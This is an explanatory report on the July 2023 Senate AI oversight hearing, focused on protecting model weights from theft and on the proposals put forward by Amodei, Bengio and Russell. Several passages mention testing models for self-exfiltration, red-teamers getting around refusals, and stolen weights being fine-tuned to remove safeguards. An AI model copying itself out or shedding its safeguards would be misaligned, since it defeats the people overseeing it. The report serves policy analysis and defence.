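# The July 2023 US Senate hearing on AI oversight and the call to protect AI models from theft

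## What the hearing was and why model theft was an issue in 2023

On 25 July 2023, three witnesses told a subcommittee of the United States Senate how they thought Congress should regulate artificial intelligence (AI). They were Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, university professors who had worked in the field for decades. Much of the hearing covered subjects that senators already knew from their fights over social media, such as election disinformation, privacy and the power of a few large companies. Amodei's first recommendation was on a less familiar subject. He asked Congress to secure what he called the AI supply chain, which runs from chip-making equipment to chips to the trained models on AI companies' servers. A trained model can be stolen by copying the computer files that make it up.

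### The hearing

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law had eleven members in 2023. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, was its ranking member, the senior senator of the minority party. The subcommittee met in Room 226 of the Dirksen Senate Office Building from 3:07 to 5:22 p.m., according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The record lists five senators as present: Blumenthal, Hawley, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota, Jon Ossoff of Georgia and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Ossoff does not speak in the transcript, and Klobuchar and Blackburn each took one round of questions, so only Blumenthal and Hawley asked questions in the later rounds. Blumenthal remarked that many senators were flying back to Washington that day, which may partly explain the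 low attendance. He had himself landed less than an hour before.

The subcommittee gave no formal reason for choosing these three witnesses, but Blumenthal's introductions suggest why it did. Amodei ran Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, whose stated aim was to make AI that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023), a preview published that morning, took his invitation as a sign that lawmakers wanted to proceed carefully without hampering innovation, since Anthropic had released products more slowly than rivals such as OpenAI. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, had done some of the research underlying current AI, and Blumenthal introduced him as one of the field's "godfathers". Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, worked on how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves, and Blumenthal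 credited his writing and testimony with shaping regulation such as the European Union's AI Act.

Amodei was the only one of the three witnesses who headed a company with valuable models to protect. A company that sells access to a secret model benefits commercially when the government helps keep it secret. That does not make his argument wrong, but it is a reason to judge the argument on its merits rather than trust it because of his position.

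At a subcommittee hearing, senators can put witnesses under oath, question them and publish their testimony. A hearing cannot make law or order a company to do anything. To become law, a bill normally has to clear the full committee, pass the Senate and the House, and get the president's signature, and most bills fail. Blumenthal said the purpose of the day was "to lay the ground for legislation". Hawley praised the hearings but complained of "absolutely zero movement" toward bringing serious technology bills to the Senate floor.

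The subcommittee took no vote on 25 July. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks so that colleagues could send the witnesses written questions. The printed volume includes the witnesses' prepared statements and a newspaper article that Hawley submitted, but no written questions or answers.

### Weights, and why a copy is hard to undo

The models are neural networks. When someone types a question, a program turns the words into numbers and produces an answer through a very long series of multiplications and additions. Most of the numbers it multiplies by are the model's weights. These start out more or less random, and training adjusts them a little at a time, over enormous quantities of text, until the answers are useful. At the hearing, Russell spoke of "circuits with billions or trillions of adjustable parameters", and RAND, a policy research organisation, uses "weights" for all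 the parameters that a model learns in training. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023), written by the law firm WilmerHale for its clients, describes weights as the mathematical instructions that let a model function. This is roughly right, but weights are numbers and need a program to run them, and the program is easier to replace than the weights.

Model weights are expensive to produce but cost almost nothing to copy. Bengio mentioned a cost of a hundred million dollars for training a large model, and Amodei spoke of tens or even hundreds of millions. The largest version of LLaMA, a language model that Meta released in February 2023, has 65 billion parameters. In a common format that uses two bytes per parameter, they take up 130 gigabytes. A pocket-sized disk can hold a model ten times as large, and a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer the 130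 gigabytes in under twenty minutes.

Running a stolen copy of a model takes far fewer computers than training the model did. Bengio told the senators that a person could tune a finished model for a task such as trolling without huge computing resources. The weights alone do not give a thief the training data, the developer's research code or the staff who know how to build the next model. The stolen copy works, but it does not include the developer's later improvements, so the theft matters most when the model is new and ahead of what everyone else has.

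When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer has the controls Amodei listed. It can monitor how people use the model, cut off users who abuse it, and change what the model will do. These controls work because every request passes through the developer's servers. They don't apply to a copy elsewhere, which runs without contacting the developer. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't prevent misuse of a copy either, because the effects of that training are in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further until the refusals weaken or stop.

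Courts can punish someone who steals a model and order a website to take the file down, but they have no practical way to find every copy that already exists. Theft also leaves the original on the owner's server, so a company may not learn of it until a copy turns up somewhere, if one ever does.

### Four ways a model can leave its developer's hands

The debate of 2023 often ran theft, leaks and publication together. The remedies differ a good deal, so it is worth keeping them apart.

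American officials were already worried about theft by outsiders, meaning a break-in by criminals or a foreign government's hackers. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, an analysis by Ee and O'Brien for the research organisation GovAI, reports that Paul Nakasone, then head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said that the government had briefed AI companies on cybersecurity. The analysis does not name a case in which a foreign state had taken a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its time.

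An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks a model. Firewalls do little to stop employees who already have access to the network. Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* (2023), published on the day of the hearing, recommends two-party control, under which no one has standing access to critical systems and anyone who needs it must ask a coworker for temporary access and give a reason. In practice, insider and outsider threats overlap. A hacker with an employee's password looks like the employee, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit staff instead of attacking the network. Two-party control helps in both cases because one stolen password or disloyal employee is no longer enough to gain access.

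In an open-weight release, which most people in 2023 called "open source", the developer chooses to publish a model's weights for anyone to download, so there is no theft. Meta released Llama 2 this way in the same month as the hearing. Supporters argue that publication lets outside researchers examine a model, find its faults and build on it, and that it keeps the technology from belonging to only a few firms. But the developer loses control of the weights just as it would after a leak, because it cannot take the files back. Better security cannot prevent a release that the owner intends. A government that wants to prevent one has to limit what companies may publish, which is much more contested than asking them to improve security.

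Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights. Someone sends the model many questions through its public service, collects the answers and trains another model on them. Researchers at Stanford gave an early demonstration in March 2023 with Alpaca, a chatbot they made by training a small version of LLaMA on about 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Guarding the server room does not prevent distillation, so the developer has to spot suspicious patterns of questions or restrict who may ask them. Neither the senators nor the witnesses brought up distillation in the hearing room, and the supply chain Amodei described there ends with the model on the server.

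Some people also worried that a model could copy itself to other machines without a human thief. In 2023 this was mainly something to test for. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told the same subcommittee in May that models should be tested before deployment to see whether they can "self-exfiltrate into the wild."

### What had happened by July

Altman's appearance on 16 May had opened the subcommittee's series on AI, and more senators attended than in July. According to the May volume of the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), nine of the subcommittee's eleven members came, along with four other senators. Blumenthal began by playing a speech written by ChatGPT and read by software that imitated his voice. Altman asked for a new agency that could grant and revoke licences to develop AI above a certain level of capability. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor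 at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide deployment, like the Food and Drug Administration's. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

The licensing proposal shaped the July hearing, where Blumenthal listed a licensing regime and a testing and auditing regime among the ideas on which he saw agreement forming. Neither one protects a model's weights from theft unless the government makes security a condition of the licence or part of the test.

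Blumenthal and Hawley already knew of one model that had spread beyond its developer's control. Meta had offered LLaMA only to researchers it approved, but by March the weights were on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central server to shut down. In a U.S. Senate letter of 6 June 2023 to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, the two senators asked how the company had assessed the risk of a leak, and wrote that such models, once public, "will always be available to bad actors". They also acknowledged that openness helps research and competition, but open-source advocates quoted in VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat* still saw the letter as a danger to their work.

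LLaMA is an awkward example of theft, however, because Meta had given the weights to people outside the company, with what the senators called "seemingly minimal protections". The senators also put the word "leak" in quotation marks. The episode shows how fast weights spread once they get out, but it is much weaker evidence of how easily a hacker could take them from a company trying to keep them secret.

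On 21 July, four days before the hearing, the Biden administration announced eight voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In the third commitment listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promise to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model ...". They would treat these weights as core intellectual property, limit access to people whose jobs require it, run a programme to detect insider threats, and store and work with the weights in an "appropriately secure environment".

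The commitment does not define that phrase. The closest it comes to a standard is the protection each company already gives its most valuable trade secrets, so a company with weak security could meet the commitment without improving it. It does not distinguish between stopping an ordinary criminal and stopping a foreign intelligence service, which is far harder and more expensive. It also does not provide for an outside audit, a deadline or a penalty. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulation covered much the same issues, and the White House described them as a first step toward binding rules.

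Where the companies' commitments to the White House concern particular models, they apply only to models more powerful overall than any released by July 2023. The text names GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the models that set this bar. OpenAI had opened GPT-4 to the public as a service but kept its weights secret. Read literally, the pledge therefore covered the successors to GPT-4 and Claude 2 but not the weights of those two models, which were among the most valuable at the time. The companies may well have guarded those weights anyway for commercial reasons.

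The commitments also allowed companies to publish their models deliberately. Ee and O'Brien point out that the companies promised to release weights only when they intended to, but did not say how they would decide. Meta could therefore sign the same pledge as a company that never published anything, and go on publishing its models. At the hearing, Blumenthal praised the commitments as a start but called them "unspecific and unenforceable".

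## Amodei's case for securing the AI supply chain

Four days after Anthropic promised the White House that it would guard its unreleased model weights, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to make security compulsory for all such companies. He made the case in a prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), and gave the senators a shorter version aloud. He argued that within two or three years, AI models may be able to supply the expert knowledge that would-be biological attackers lack. A company can train its model to refuse them and can cut off suspicious users, but these measures achieve little if an attacker can build a comparable model, steal one, or adapt one that anyone can download. He therefore argued that the United States should secure what such an attacker would need, including the models themselves.

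Much of Amodei's case depends on his forecast that AI models could become useful to bioterrorists. If they never do, theft would still be a commercial loss and perhaps a strategic one, but it would not be part of the "grave threat" to national security that he described.

### What Anthropic found about biology

Amodei wanted the senators to look two to three years ahead, when models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to use them to cause large-scale destruction. He spent little time on risks already in the news, such as bias and misinformation, or on the more distant possibility that people lose control of AI. He named cybersecurity, nuclear technology, chemistry and biology as areas of risk, but he reported a study only on biology.

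Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not on Google or in textbooks, and this scarcity helps protect the public. Anthropic had worked with biosecurity experts for six months to study whether current AI models could fill in those steps. Amodei reported that they could fill in some, "but incompletely and unreliably". He saw "a substantial risk" that the models he expected in two to three years would fill in all of them unless someone put safeguards in place.

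Amodei gave the senators no test scores and no list of the steps, presumably because a detailed account would help the people he was worried about. He offered private briefings instead. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), posted the day after the hearing, gives a few more details. ("Red teaming" means attacking a system on purpose to find its faults.) The experts spent more than 150 hours with the model, using a private interface without the monitoring on the public version, and learned to get around its refusals. The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, though not often in most areas, and larger models seemed to do better. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some tasks possible that were not possible before, but that both effects were "likely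 small today".

The study therefore supports a modest claim about 2023, while the alarming claim about 2025 and 2026 comes from extending a trend. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast soon after the hearing that many people had misunderstood it. He was not worried that a model would recite facts about smallpox, which anyone can look up. The missing pieces were more often the unwritten skills of laboratory work, such as knowing from a failed result that the temperature was too low. Models could sometimes supply these, but mostly they could not, and sometimes they made up an answer. He thought these failures were what kept people safe for the time being. When the interviewer reminded him that OpenAI had once held back GPT-2, a model that looked harmless in hindsight, Amodei answered that he was not certain this time either: "It could be 50-50." That is compatible with "a substantial risk", but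 a senator could easily have left the hearing thinking he was more certain.

Outsiders could not check the findings. Amodei told the subcommittee that all the officials he had briefed found them "disquieting", but their reaction does not measure the danger. One of the experiments Anthropic wanted to run next would compare a model's help with a search engine's. Without that baseline, it is hard to know how much the model added. Still, a 50% chance of a danger this large would be a good reason to start on security early, because good security takes years to build.

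### Where a careful company's safeguards stop

In response to the study, Anthropic adjusted its model's training to better distinguish harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. It also added filters, separate programs that screen for the kind of detailed, connected information an attacker would need. These measures help against malicious customers but not against thieves, who can train away the model's refusals and wouldn't have the filters, which run separately on Anthropic's servers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment chaired by Bengio, compares stolen closed models to open-weight ones for this reason, but adds that stolen models may come without any of the mitigations. A developer who plans to publish a model can at least remove dangerous material first.

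Amodei told the subcommittee that even if responsible developers succeeded, bad actors could build their own AI from scratch, steal it from a company's servers, or repurpose an open model once a powerful enough one existed. He proposed limits on chips and chip-making machines, which would make it harder to build a model, and cybersecurity, which would make it harder to steal one. Neither would keep a company from publishing its weights, though Amodei counted "uncontrolled release" among the dangers to the supply chain. Of his proposals, only mandatory testing could prevent a release, because a company could not lawfully publish a model that had failed.

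### From lithography machines to stored models

The supply chain Amodei described begins with semiconductor manufacturing equipment. His example was the lithography machine, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon. The second stage is the chips that companies use to train AI, such as GPUs, which were first designed for graphics but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. The last stage is the trained models, which he called vulnerable to "export" through cybertheft or uncontrolled release.

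He put "export" in quotation marks because nothing is physically shipped. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China since October 2022, and Amodei acknowledged that several governments had taken steps of this kind. In July 2023 the United States had no comparable rule for trained models. This left a gap, because a foreign laboratory that could not buy the chips might still steal the models American companies had trained on them. Theft would let it bypass the two earlier links in the supply chain, which is a good argument for treating all three as one problem.

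Some links are easier to guard than others, though. Few companies make the machines or the most advanced chips, and both are physical objects that have to cross a border. A model is harder to guard because a thief has to copy it only once, whereas a smuggler has to move every chip that will be used.

"Supply chain" was also a slightly confusing term, because Amodei was mostly concerned with what might leak out of AI developers. In computer security, the term usually means the outside components that a developer takes in, any of which might be faulty or sabotaged. *Andrew Lohn's Testimony Before House of Representatives Science, Space and Technology Subcommittees* used "artificial intelligence supply chain" in that sense, for the datasets and models that researchers share with one another.

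Amodei's one concrete request for the last link in the supply chain was that companies developing frontier AI systems, including Anthropic, "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" in how they store those systems. "Have to" makes this a legal duty, unlike the promise to the White House. The request appears only in his written testimony. At the hearing, he briefly mentioned the security of models stored on companies' servers but did not propose the rule, so a senator who had not read the testimony would not have heard about it.

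### Why it came first

Amodei's second recommendation was a testing and auditing regime. New and more powerful models would have to pass safety tests during development and before release, with priority given to national security risks. His third was funding for research on testing AI, a science he considered much less mature than the testing of cars or aeroplanes. He suggested that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, oversee the work, and he supported a proposed National AI Research Resource that would help outside researchers study the risks.

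He warned that strict tests might cause "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this might be necessary. The warning helps explain the order of his list. A country that holds back its own companies may lose its lead to competitors who carry on, and may lose it overnight if they can steal the latest model. Amodei testified that securing the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to impose rigorous standards at home. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Amodei Warns US Senators of AI-Powered Weapons* (2023) printed this as "growing room", which obscures his point that America needed time.

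Amodei's reasoning began with the supply chain, but it was probably not his top priority. When Hawley asked each witness at the end of the hearing for one or two things Congress should do right away, Amodei chose testing.

### How long a stolen model stays valuable

To show how fast AI was moving, Amodei gave the senators three growth rates. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, the speed of chips was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. The power of an AI system, he said, is roughly the product of the three. Doubling every two years means multiplying by the square root of two, about 1.41, each year. His figures then give:

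| | Slow case | Fast case |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips, per year | × 2 | × 5 |
| Speed of chips, per year | × 1.41 | × 2 |
| Efficiency of algorithms, per year | × 2 | × 2 |
| All three after one year | × 5.7 | × 20 |
| After two years | × 32 | × 400 |
| After three years | × 181 | × 8,000 |

The table shows growth in the effective computing power used for training. A model trained with twenty times as much is better, but not twenty times better, and the figures don't show when it will learn a particular skill. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes a model's measured performance, which rises smoothly, from its practical capabilities, which may appear abruptly. The table therefore makes Amodei's two-to-three-year forecast plausible but does not prove it.

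If a rival copied a frontier model on the day its developer finished training it, the newest models a year later would have had 5.7 to 20 times as much effective computing power, while the copy would be no better. It would soon be outdated, and the rival would have to steal again to keep up with American companies. The same growth rates can be used to estimate the effect of taking the breathing room Amodei wanted. If the leaders paused for six months while others kept growing at these rates, the leaders would lose a factor of between 2.4 and 4.5 in effective computing power relative to the others.

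Leading developers increase their computing power partly by buying more chips, which a follower with a fixed budget can't do. On Amodei's figures, a follower that keeps the same number of chips, always the newest, and adopts every improvement in algorithms increases its effective computing power by only a factor of 2.8 to 4 a year. If it starts with a hundredth of the computing power used to train a frontier model, it needs 3.3 to 4.4 years to train an equal one. Stealing the model would save it that time.

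Later estimates shorten that wait. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every year, as Amodei estimated, closing a hundredfold gap would take 6.6 years without better chips. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which would close the gap in 2.6 years. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year for developers who are catching up, which would close the gap in 1.1 to 1.7 years. These figures all assume that the improvements spread, but leading companies keep many of them secret. A spy who took the training methods as well as the weights would also keep benefiting after the stolen model was out of date.

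The argument so far is about who is ahead. The danger of a biological attack does not depend on that, because a model good enough to guide an attack stays good enough after better models come out. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly distinguishes two harms of theft: an adversary might erase years of technological advantage, or might strip out a model's safeguards and spread the unrestricted version.

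Better models may still help defenders. Pilz and colleagues expect this to work fairly well in cybersecurity, where the owner of a stronger model can find and repair software flaws before anyone exploits them with a weaker one. Defence looks harder in biology, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. An old stolen model could therefore become nearly harmless for hacking but remain dangerous in biology, the field Amodei cared about most.

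In every field, theft makes less difference as open-weight models catch up, because an attacker who can download an equally capable model has no need to steal one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026. Barry found a longer lag for hacking skills in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. If dangerous biological skills spread at about the same pace, perfect security at every leading company would delay them by only some months, unless developers also hold back open releases or remove the dangerous knowledge first. That delay could be worth a lot. Pilz and colleagues argue that society's ability to protect itself depends on the time between the discovery of a harmful capability and its spread. But the delay is a much smaller benefit than keeping the capability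 out of the wrong hands permanently.

### Frontier Model Security

Amodei did not spell out the stringent standards in his testimony, but said that Anthropic had shared its views on good practice with the government and other laboratories. The company published those views in *Frontier Model Security* on the day of the hearing. The post says companies should protect frontier models, and the research behind them, far better than is normal for commercial technology. Anthropic later answered the British government with *Security controls including securing model weights*, which mostly refers the reader back to the post.

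Its main recommendation is two-party control, which requires an engineer to get a coworker's approval for temporary access to a critical system. The most secure vaults similarly require two people with separate keys. Anthropic wanted the rule to apply to every system used to develop, train, host and deploy frontier models, whereas Amodei's written request covered only storage.

Training a large model takes many teams, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that many people end up with access to the weights. This makes it worthwhile to require two people to copy them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fifty engineers can each copy a model on their own, and that each has a one in a thousand chance of deciding to steal it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does is about 5 per cent. If a theft takes two engineers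 who each decide independently, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent.

But a thief may need only a careless coworker rather than a willing partner. If coworkers approve one bad request in five without reading it carefully, the risk rises back to about 1 per cent, and the thief can ask again the next week. If a foreign intelligence service recruits both engineers, their decisions are not independent.

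The rule works against a hacker with one engineer's stolen password only if the coworker notices that the request is strange. It does not stop an engineer who has an honest reason for an hour's access and copies the file during that hour, or a hacker who takes over the engineer's laptop after the approval. A flaw in the software that checks approvals would let an attacker get access without asking anybody. Anthropic did not treat the rule as sufficient for long. By 2025, according to its *Activating ASL3 Protections*, two-party authorisation was one of more than 100 controls, which also included limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Those limits make theft during an approved hour harder, because a very large file takes a long time to transfer at a restricted speed.

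Anthropic recommended two existing sets of practices for the software around the models, NIST's Secure Software Development Framework and Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Together, they give each piece of software a chain of custody, which lets someone trace a deployed model back to the company that made it. This mainly protects against tampering. It would help show that nobody had altered a model on its way to the customer, but it does less to keep the weights secret.

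The post also recommended that the government treat frontier AI companies much as it treats critical infrastructure such as financial services. Companies and agencies would then share warnings about attackers, so small laboratories would learn of threats they could not discover themselves. However, sharing warnings does not oblige anyone to act on them.

Amodei told Congress that compliance should be mandatory, but the post has many of the measures starting as voluntary and says that "in time it may be appropriate" to mandate them. Short of a mandate, the government could use its purchasing power. A 2021 executive order had led to security requirements for federal software suppliers, and software companies invested heavily to keep their contracts. Anthropic expected the same requirements to reach most of the AI industry, because many developers train and run their models on computers owned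 by cloud companies that sell to the government. This approach could work before Congress passed any law. However, it would miss a developer that had its own data centres and no federal customers, and a cloud company cannot easily control whom an AI company's own staff let in.

### Objections at the time

Anthropic was asking for rules that it was already preparing to follow, and established companies often gain from rules that newcomers cannot afford. Two senators raised concerns that also apply to model security, although neither was discussing it. Hawley questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic and called control of AI by a handful of companies "a huge, huge problem". Blumenthal warned that agencies often become captives of the industries they regulate.

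According to the post, even new laboratories without a big company's resources can adopt two-party control. That seems right, since the rule takes more staff time than money, and Anthropic itself had only about 150 employees. The argument is less convincing for stronger protection. Amodei said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that an attacker might walk into a data centre to take the data, and that companies would have to build future centres in a very special way. Few companies could afford that. But his request applied only to developers of frontier systems, and a company that can spend a hundred million dollars on training can probably afford guards. Whether the requirement stayed that narrow would depend on who defined "frontier".

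Anthropic's security chief, Jason Clinton, told VentureBeat in late 2023 that the company cared much more about preventing the spread of a dangerous technology than about protecting its intellectual property. He spent almost half his time protecting the one file that held Claude's weights. Outsiders cannot verify the company's motive, but either motive calls for the same security measures.

Supporters of open models objected to the idea of locking weights away. A Stanford policy brief quoted by VentureBeat found "quite limited" evidence that open models add risk beyond that of closed models and existing technology. Nicolas Patry, an engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts open models, said that security usually comes from openness because anyone can inspect the code. William Falcon of Lightning AI thought it was too late to lock weights away, since people already knew how to train models and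 many weights were free to download.

These are good arguments about the models of 2023, and the other side mostly conceded that. Clinton agreed that current open models did not pose the biggest risks, and Amodei told the senators that the risks of those released so far were "relatively limited". They were worried about later models. Patry's point also applies better to ordinary software than to model weights. When someone finds a security flaw in open-source code, users can install a fix. Heather Frase of Georgetown University told VentureBeat that the people most likely to suffer from an open model are the victims someone targets with it, not its users, and those victims have no fix to install.

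The benefits of openness have grown since then as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market. It does so under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. A rule about how companies store unpublished models would not have affected this work. Amodei invited the dispute by putting theft and "uncontrolled release" in the same line of his testimony, as though one policy could deal with both.

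The vagueness of the request is harder to defend. Amodei's written testimony doesn't specify a security standard, the kind of attacker a company should be able to withstand, or an agency to check compliance, although he proposed NIST for the testing regime. The post fills part of this gap with its named practices and with procurement, and it calls for NIST to extend its software framework to cover model development. But a company can follow good practices and still lose its weights to a capable spy.

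Anthropic replied that the rules would have to develop step by step, in consultation with government and industry. That was reasonable in 2023, when hardly anyone had tried to secure something like this and the company was still putting its own recommendations into effect. Amodei came closer to a real standard on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that stealing from Anthropic should cost more than training one's own model. "We're not there yet", he added, and said that a state would succeed if it made stealing Claude 2's weights its top priority.

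The test works best for a rich competitor who could either train a model or steal one, and less well for the attackers in the biology study. Amodei noted that training a model also takes talent. A terrorist group without that talent cannot train a frontier model at any price, so a stolen one could be worth more to the group than the developer spent.

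## What Bengio and Russell proposed for keeping models from bad actors

In his opening statement, Bengio asked for regulation based on licences, much more research on AI safety, and research on defences against dangerous AI. Russell asked for a right to know when one is dealing with a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, a kill switch, and the recall of systems that break the rules. Amodei made security standards for AI companies a main recommendation, but neither Bengio nor Russell did.

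To keep powerful AI models from bad actors, Bengio's written testimony proposed limiting who may have them, and Russell's proposed changing the computers that run them. Both men also feared that people could lose control of AI even if no one stole it. Better security against theft doesn't help a company that has built a system it cannot control, which may be why neither man started with security.

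### Bengio's four factors

AI can do major harm only under certain conditions, as Bengio argued in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023). He grouped these conditions into four factors that governments can influence:

- Access: who can get at a powerful system, and what rules and incentives they have to use it safely.
- Misalignment: the gap between what people want a system to do and what it does.
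- Raw intellectual power: how well a system understands the world and makes plans, which depends on its algorithms, computing power and data.
- Scope of actions: what a system can affect, directly or by influencing people, and how well society can limit the damage. An AI system that controls weapons can do more harm than one that controls the heating.

Bengio called these factors choke points, since a government can reduce the danger at any of them. Theft defeats several controls at once, because the thief gains access, decides what to connect the model to, and can give it new goals. Bengio explained that changing the goals is easy because they are separate from the system's skill in reaching them. Just by changing the instructions, a person can replace a harmless task, such as summarising a report, with a harmful one, such as producing disinformation, without reducing the intellectual power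 that made the model worth stealing.

### Licences for people as well as companies

Bengio illustrated limited access with airline pilots and people with national security clearances, who are few and have been assessed for skill and trustworthiness. He proposed licences for the companies and people with access to highly capable systems, and he wanted regulators to monitor those systems and who works with them. Developers would register any advanced model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Only licensed people and organisations could access the source code or trained model of a system above "a critical threshold of competency".

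Bengio probably meant that people with direct access to the model would need a licence, while the public could go on using it through its developer's service. His proposal could also be read as requiring a licence for everyone who types a question into a chatbot, but he summed up access as "who can tinker with powerful AIs" and separately proposed partly automated screening of the requests people send.

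Licensing would cover publication as well as theft, because a company that put such a model online for anyone to download would be giving it to people without licences. Amodei's cybersecurity standards concerned only how companies store their models. Licensing would also address insider threats earlier than two-party control, by limiting who can become an engineer with access to the model rather than what that engineer can do alone. But vetting sometimes fails, as it did with Edward Snowden, who had a security clearance when he copied the National Security Agency's files.

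The comparison with pilots is weaker. Airliners are large, expensive and parked behind airport fences, so few unlicensed people get the chance to fly one. Licensing AI models would let the government punish unlicensed holders, but it would not make the model files harder to copy.

Bengio did not say where the threshold of competency should lie. Regulators can estimate computing power before training starts, but they can measure competence only once there is a model to test, and by then the model could be stolen. But a limit on computing power goes out of date. At the sixfold yearly improvement that Epoch AI later estimated, developers could match a model at the limit three years later with 1/216 of its computing power, and they would not have to register the new model. Limiting access by competence, as Bengio proposed, avoids this problem if the tests are good enough.

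Bengio warned that his own proposal to let only licensed organisations hold the best models could leave power with "a few unelected individuals and/or large profit-driven companies". He proposed using public funding or a duty to serve the global public good to make a substantial fraction of the licensed organisations share the benefits. This would do more to share the benefits than to share control, because the remaining licence holders could still be a few large companies.

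Sharing power among more organisations also makes theft more likely, because each organisation that holds a powerful model is another place to steal one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each holder has a 2 per cent chance of having its model stolen in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft that year is then about 10 per cent with five holders and about 40 per cent with twenty-five. A government that wanted many licence holders would therefore have to demand better security from each of them, and public or non-profit organisations might need help to pay for it.

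### Secure laboratories and a treaty

Bengio's testimony also calls for "highly secure and decentralized laboratories operating under multilateral oversight". These laboratories would develop countermeasures against rogue AI systems and against bad actors who use AI, rather than store companies' frontier models. He wrote in *My testimony in front of the U.S. Senate* that he wanted them "because no legislation perfectly protects the public", so he assumed that some dangerous systems would get past the licences.

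Bengio gave more detail nine days after the hearing in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), addressed to a working group of the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The laboratories would be independent non-profits funded mostly by government. They would work much like academic laboratories but do classified research and share it only within the network. They would also coordinate with the security services of participating democracies to understand the threats and put the defences in place.

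Bengio preferred several laboratories to one because they could try different ideas, and because the network would survive if one member country stopped being a democracy. The second reason is serious, but having several laboratories again means more places to guard. A government that turned hostile would also have a laboratory on its own soil that already held some of the network's secrets.

Bengio's proposal for a treaty comes closest to what Amodei wanted. He thought the world needed a United Nations agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency to standardise "access permissions, cybersecurity countermeasures, safety restrictions and fairness requirements". National regulators would enforce minimum standards, and trade barriers would put pressure on countries that did not comply. Cybersecurity is one item in this list, which comes near the end of his testimony, and he did not say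 what the countermeasures should be.

The nuclear comparison fits the companies' duties better than it fits theft. IAEA inspectors can detect missing uranium by weighing a country's stock, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could check whether a company follows the rules for access and storage, but they could not rule out copies elsewhere by counting.

Bengio told the advisory committee that the immediate priority was to talk to China. Once the two countries had agreed on principles, they could bring in the G7 and then the rest of the world. He wanted them to promise not to use powerful AI in military attacks or to destabilise each other's government and economy. The promises he listed did not cover stealing each other's models, although American officials had named China as a likely thief.

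### Russell's machines that check what they run

Russell also supported licences. In his written testimony, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he called licensing providers and registering hardware, software and perhaps large training runs a prerequisite for effective regulation. He did not think this had to be a great burden, noting that an American restaurant needs about ten kinds of permit, yet some 50,000 new restaurants open every year.

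But he did not expect licences to stop people who ignore the law. He thought bad actors might deliberately run capable, unsafe AI systems, and that the spread of open-source AI made this increasingly likely. He wrote that policing the spread of software "seems to be essentially impossible". He did not argue the point at length, but the history of file sharing supports it, since the practice survived years of lawsuits by record companies.

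Chips are easier to control because only a few producers make the most advanced ones, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. Russell therefore suggested, though not in his opening statement, that the hardware should check software before running it. Today's computers will run almost anything unless they recognise it as malicious, and he wanted to replace them with "machines that run nothing unless it's known to be safe". He described two ways to do this.

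The simpler way uses a cryptographic signature, and works roughly like this:

1. A software producer gets official approval and creates two matching numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key. Chip makers store the public key in their chips.
2. The producer computes a fingerprint of the finished software. This is a short number that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the file. The producer uses its private key to turn the fingerprint into a signature.
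3. Before running the software, a chip computes the fingerprint again and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.
4. If the two match, the chip runs the software. Otherwise it does not.

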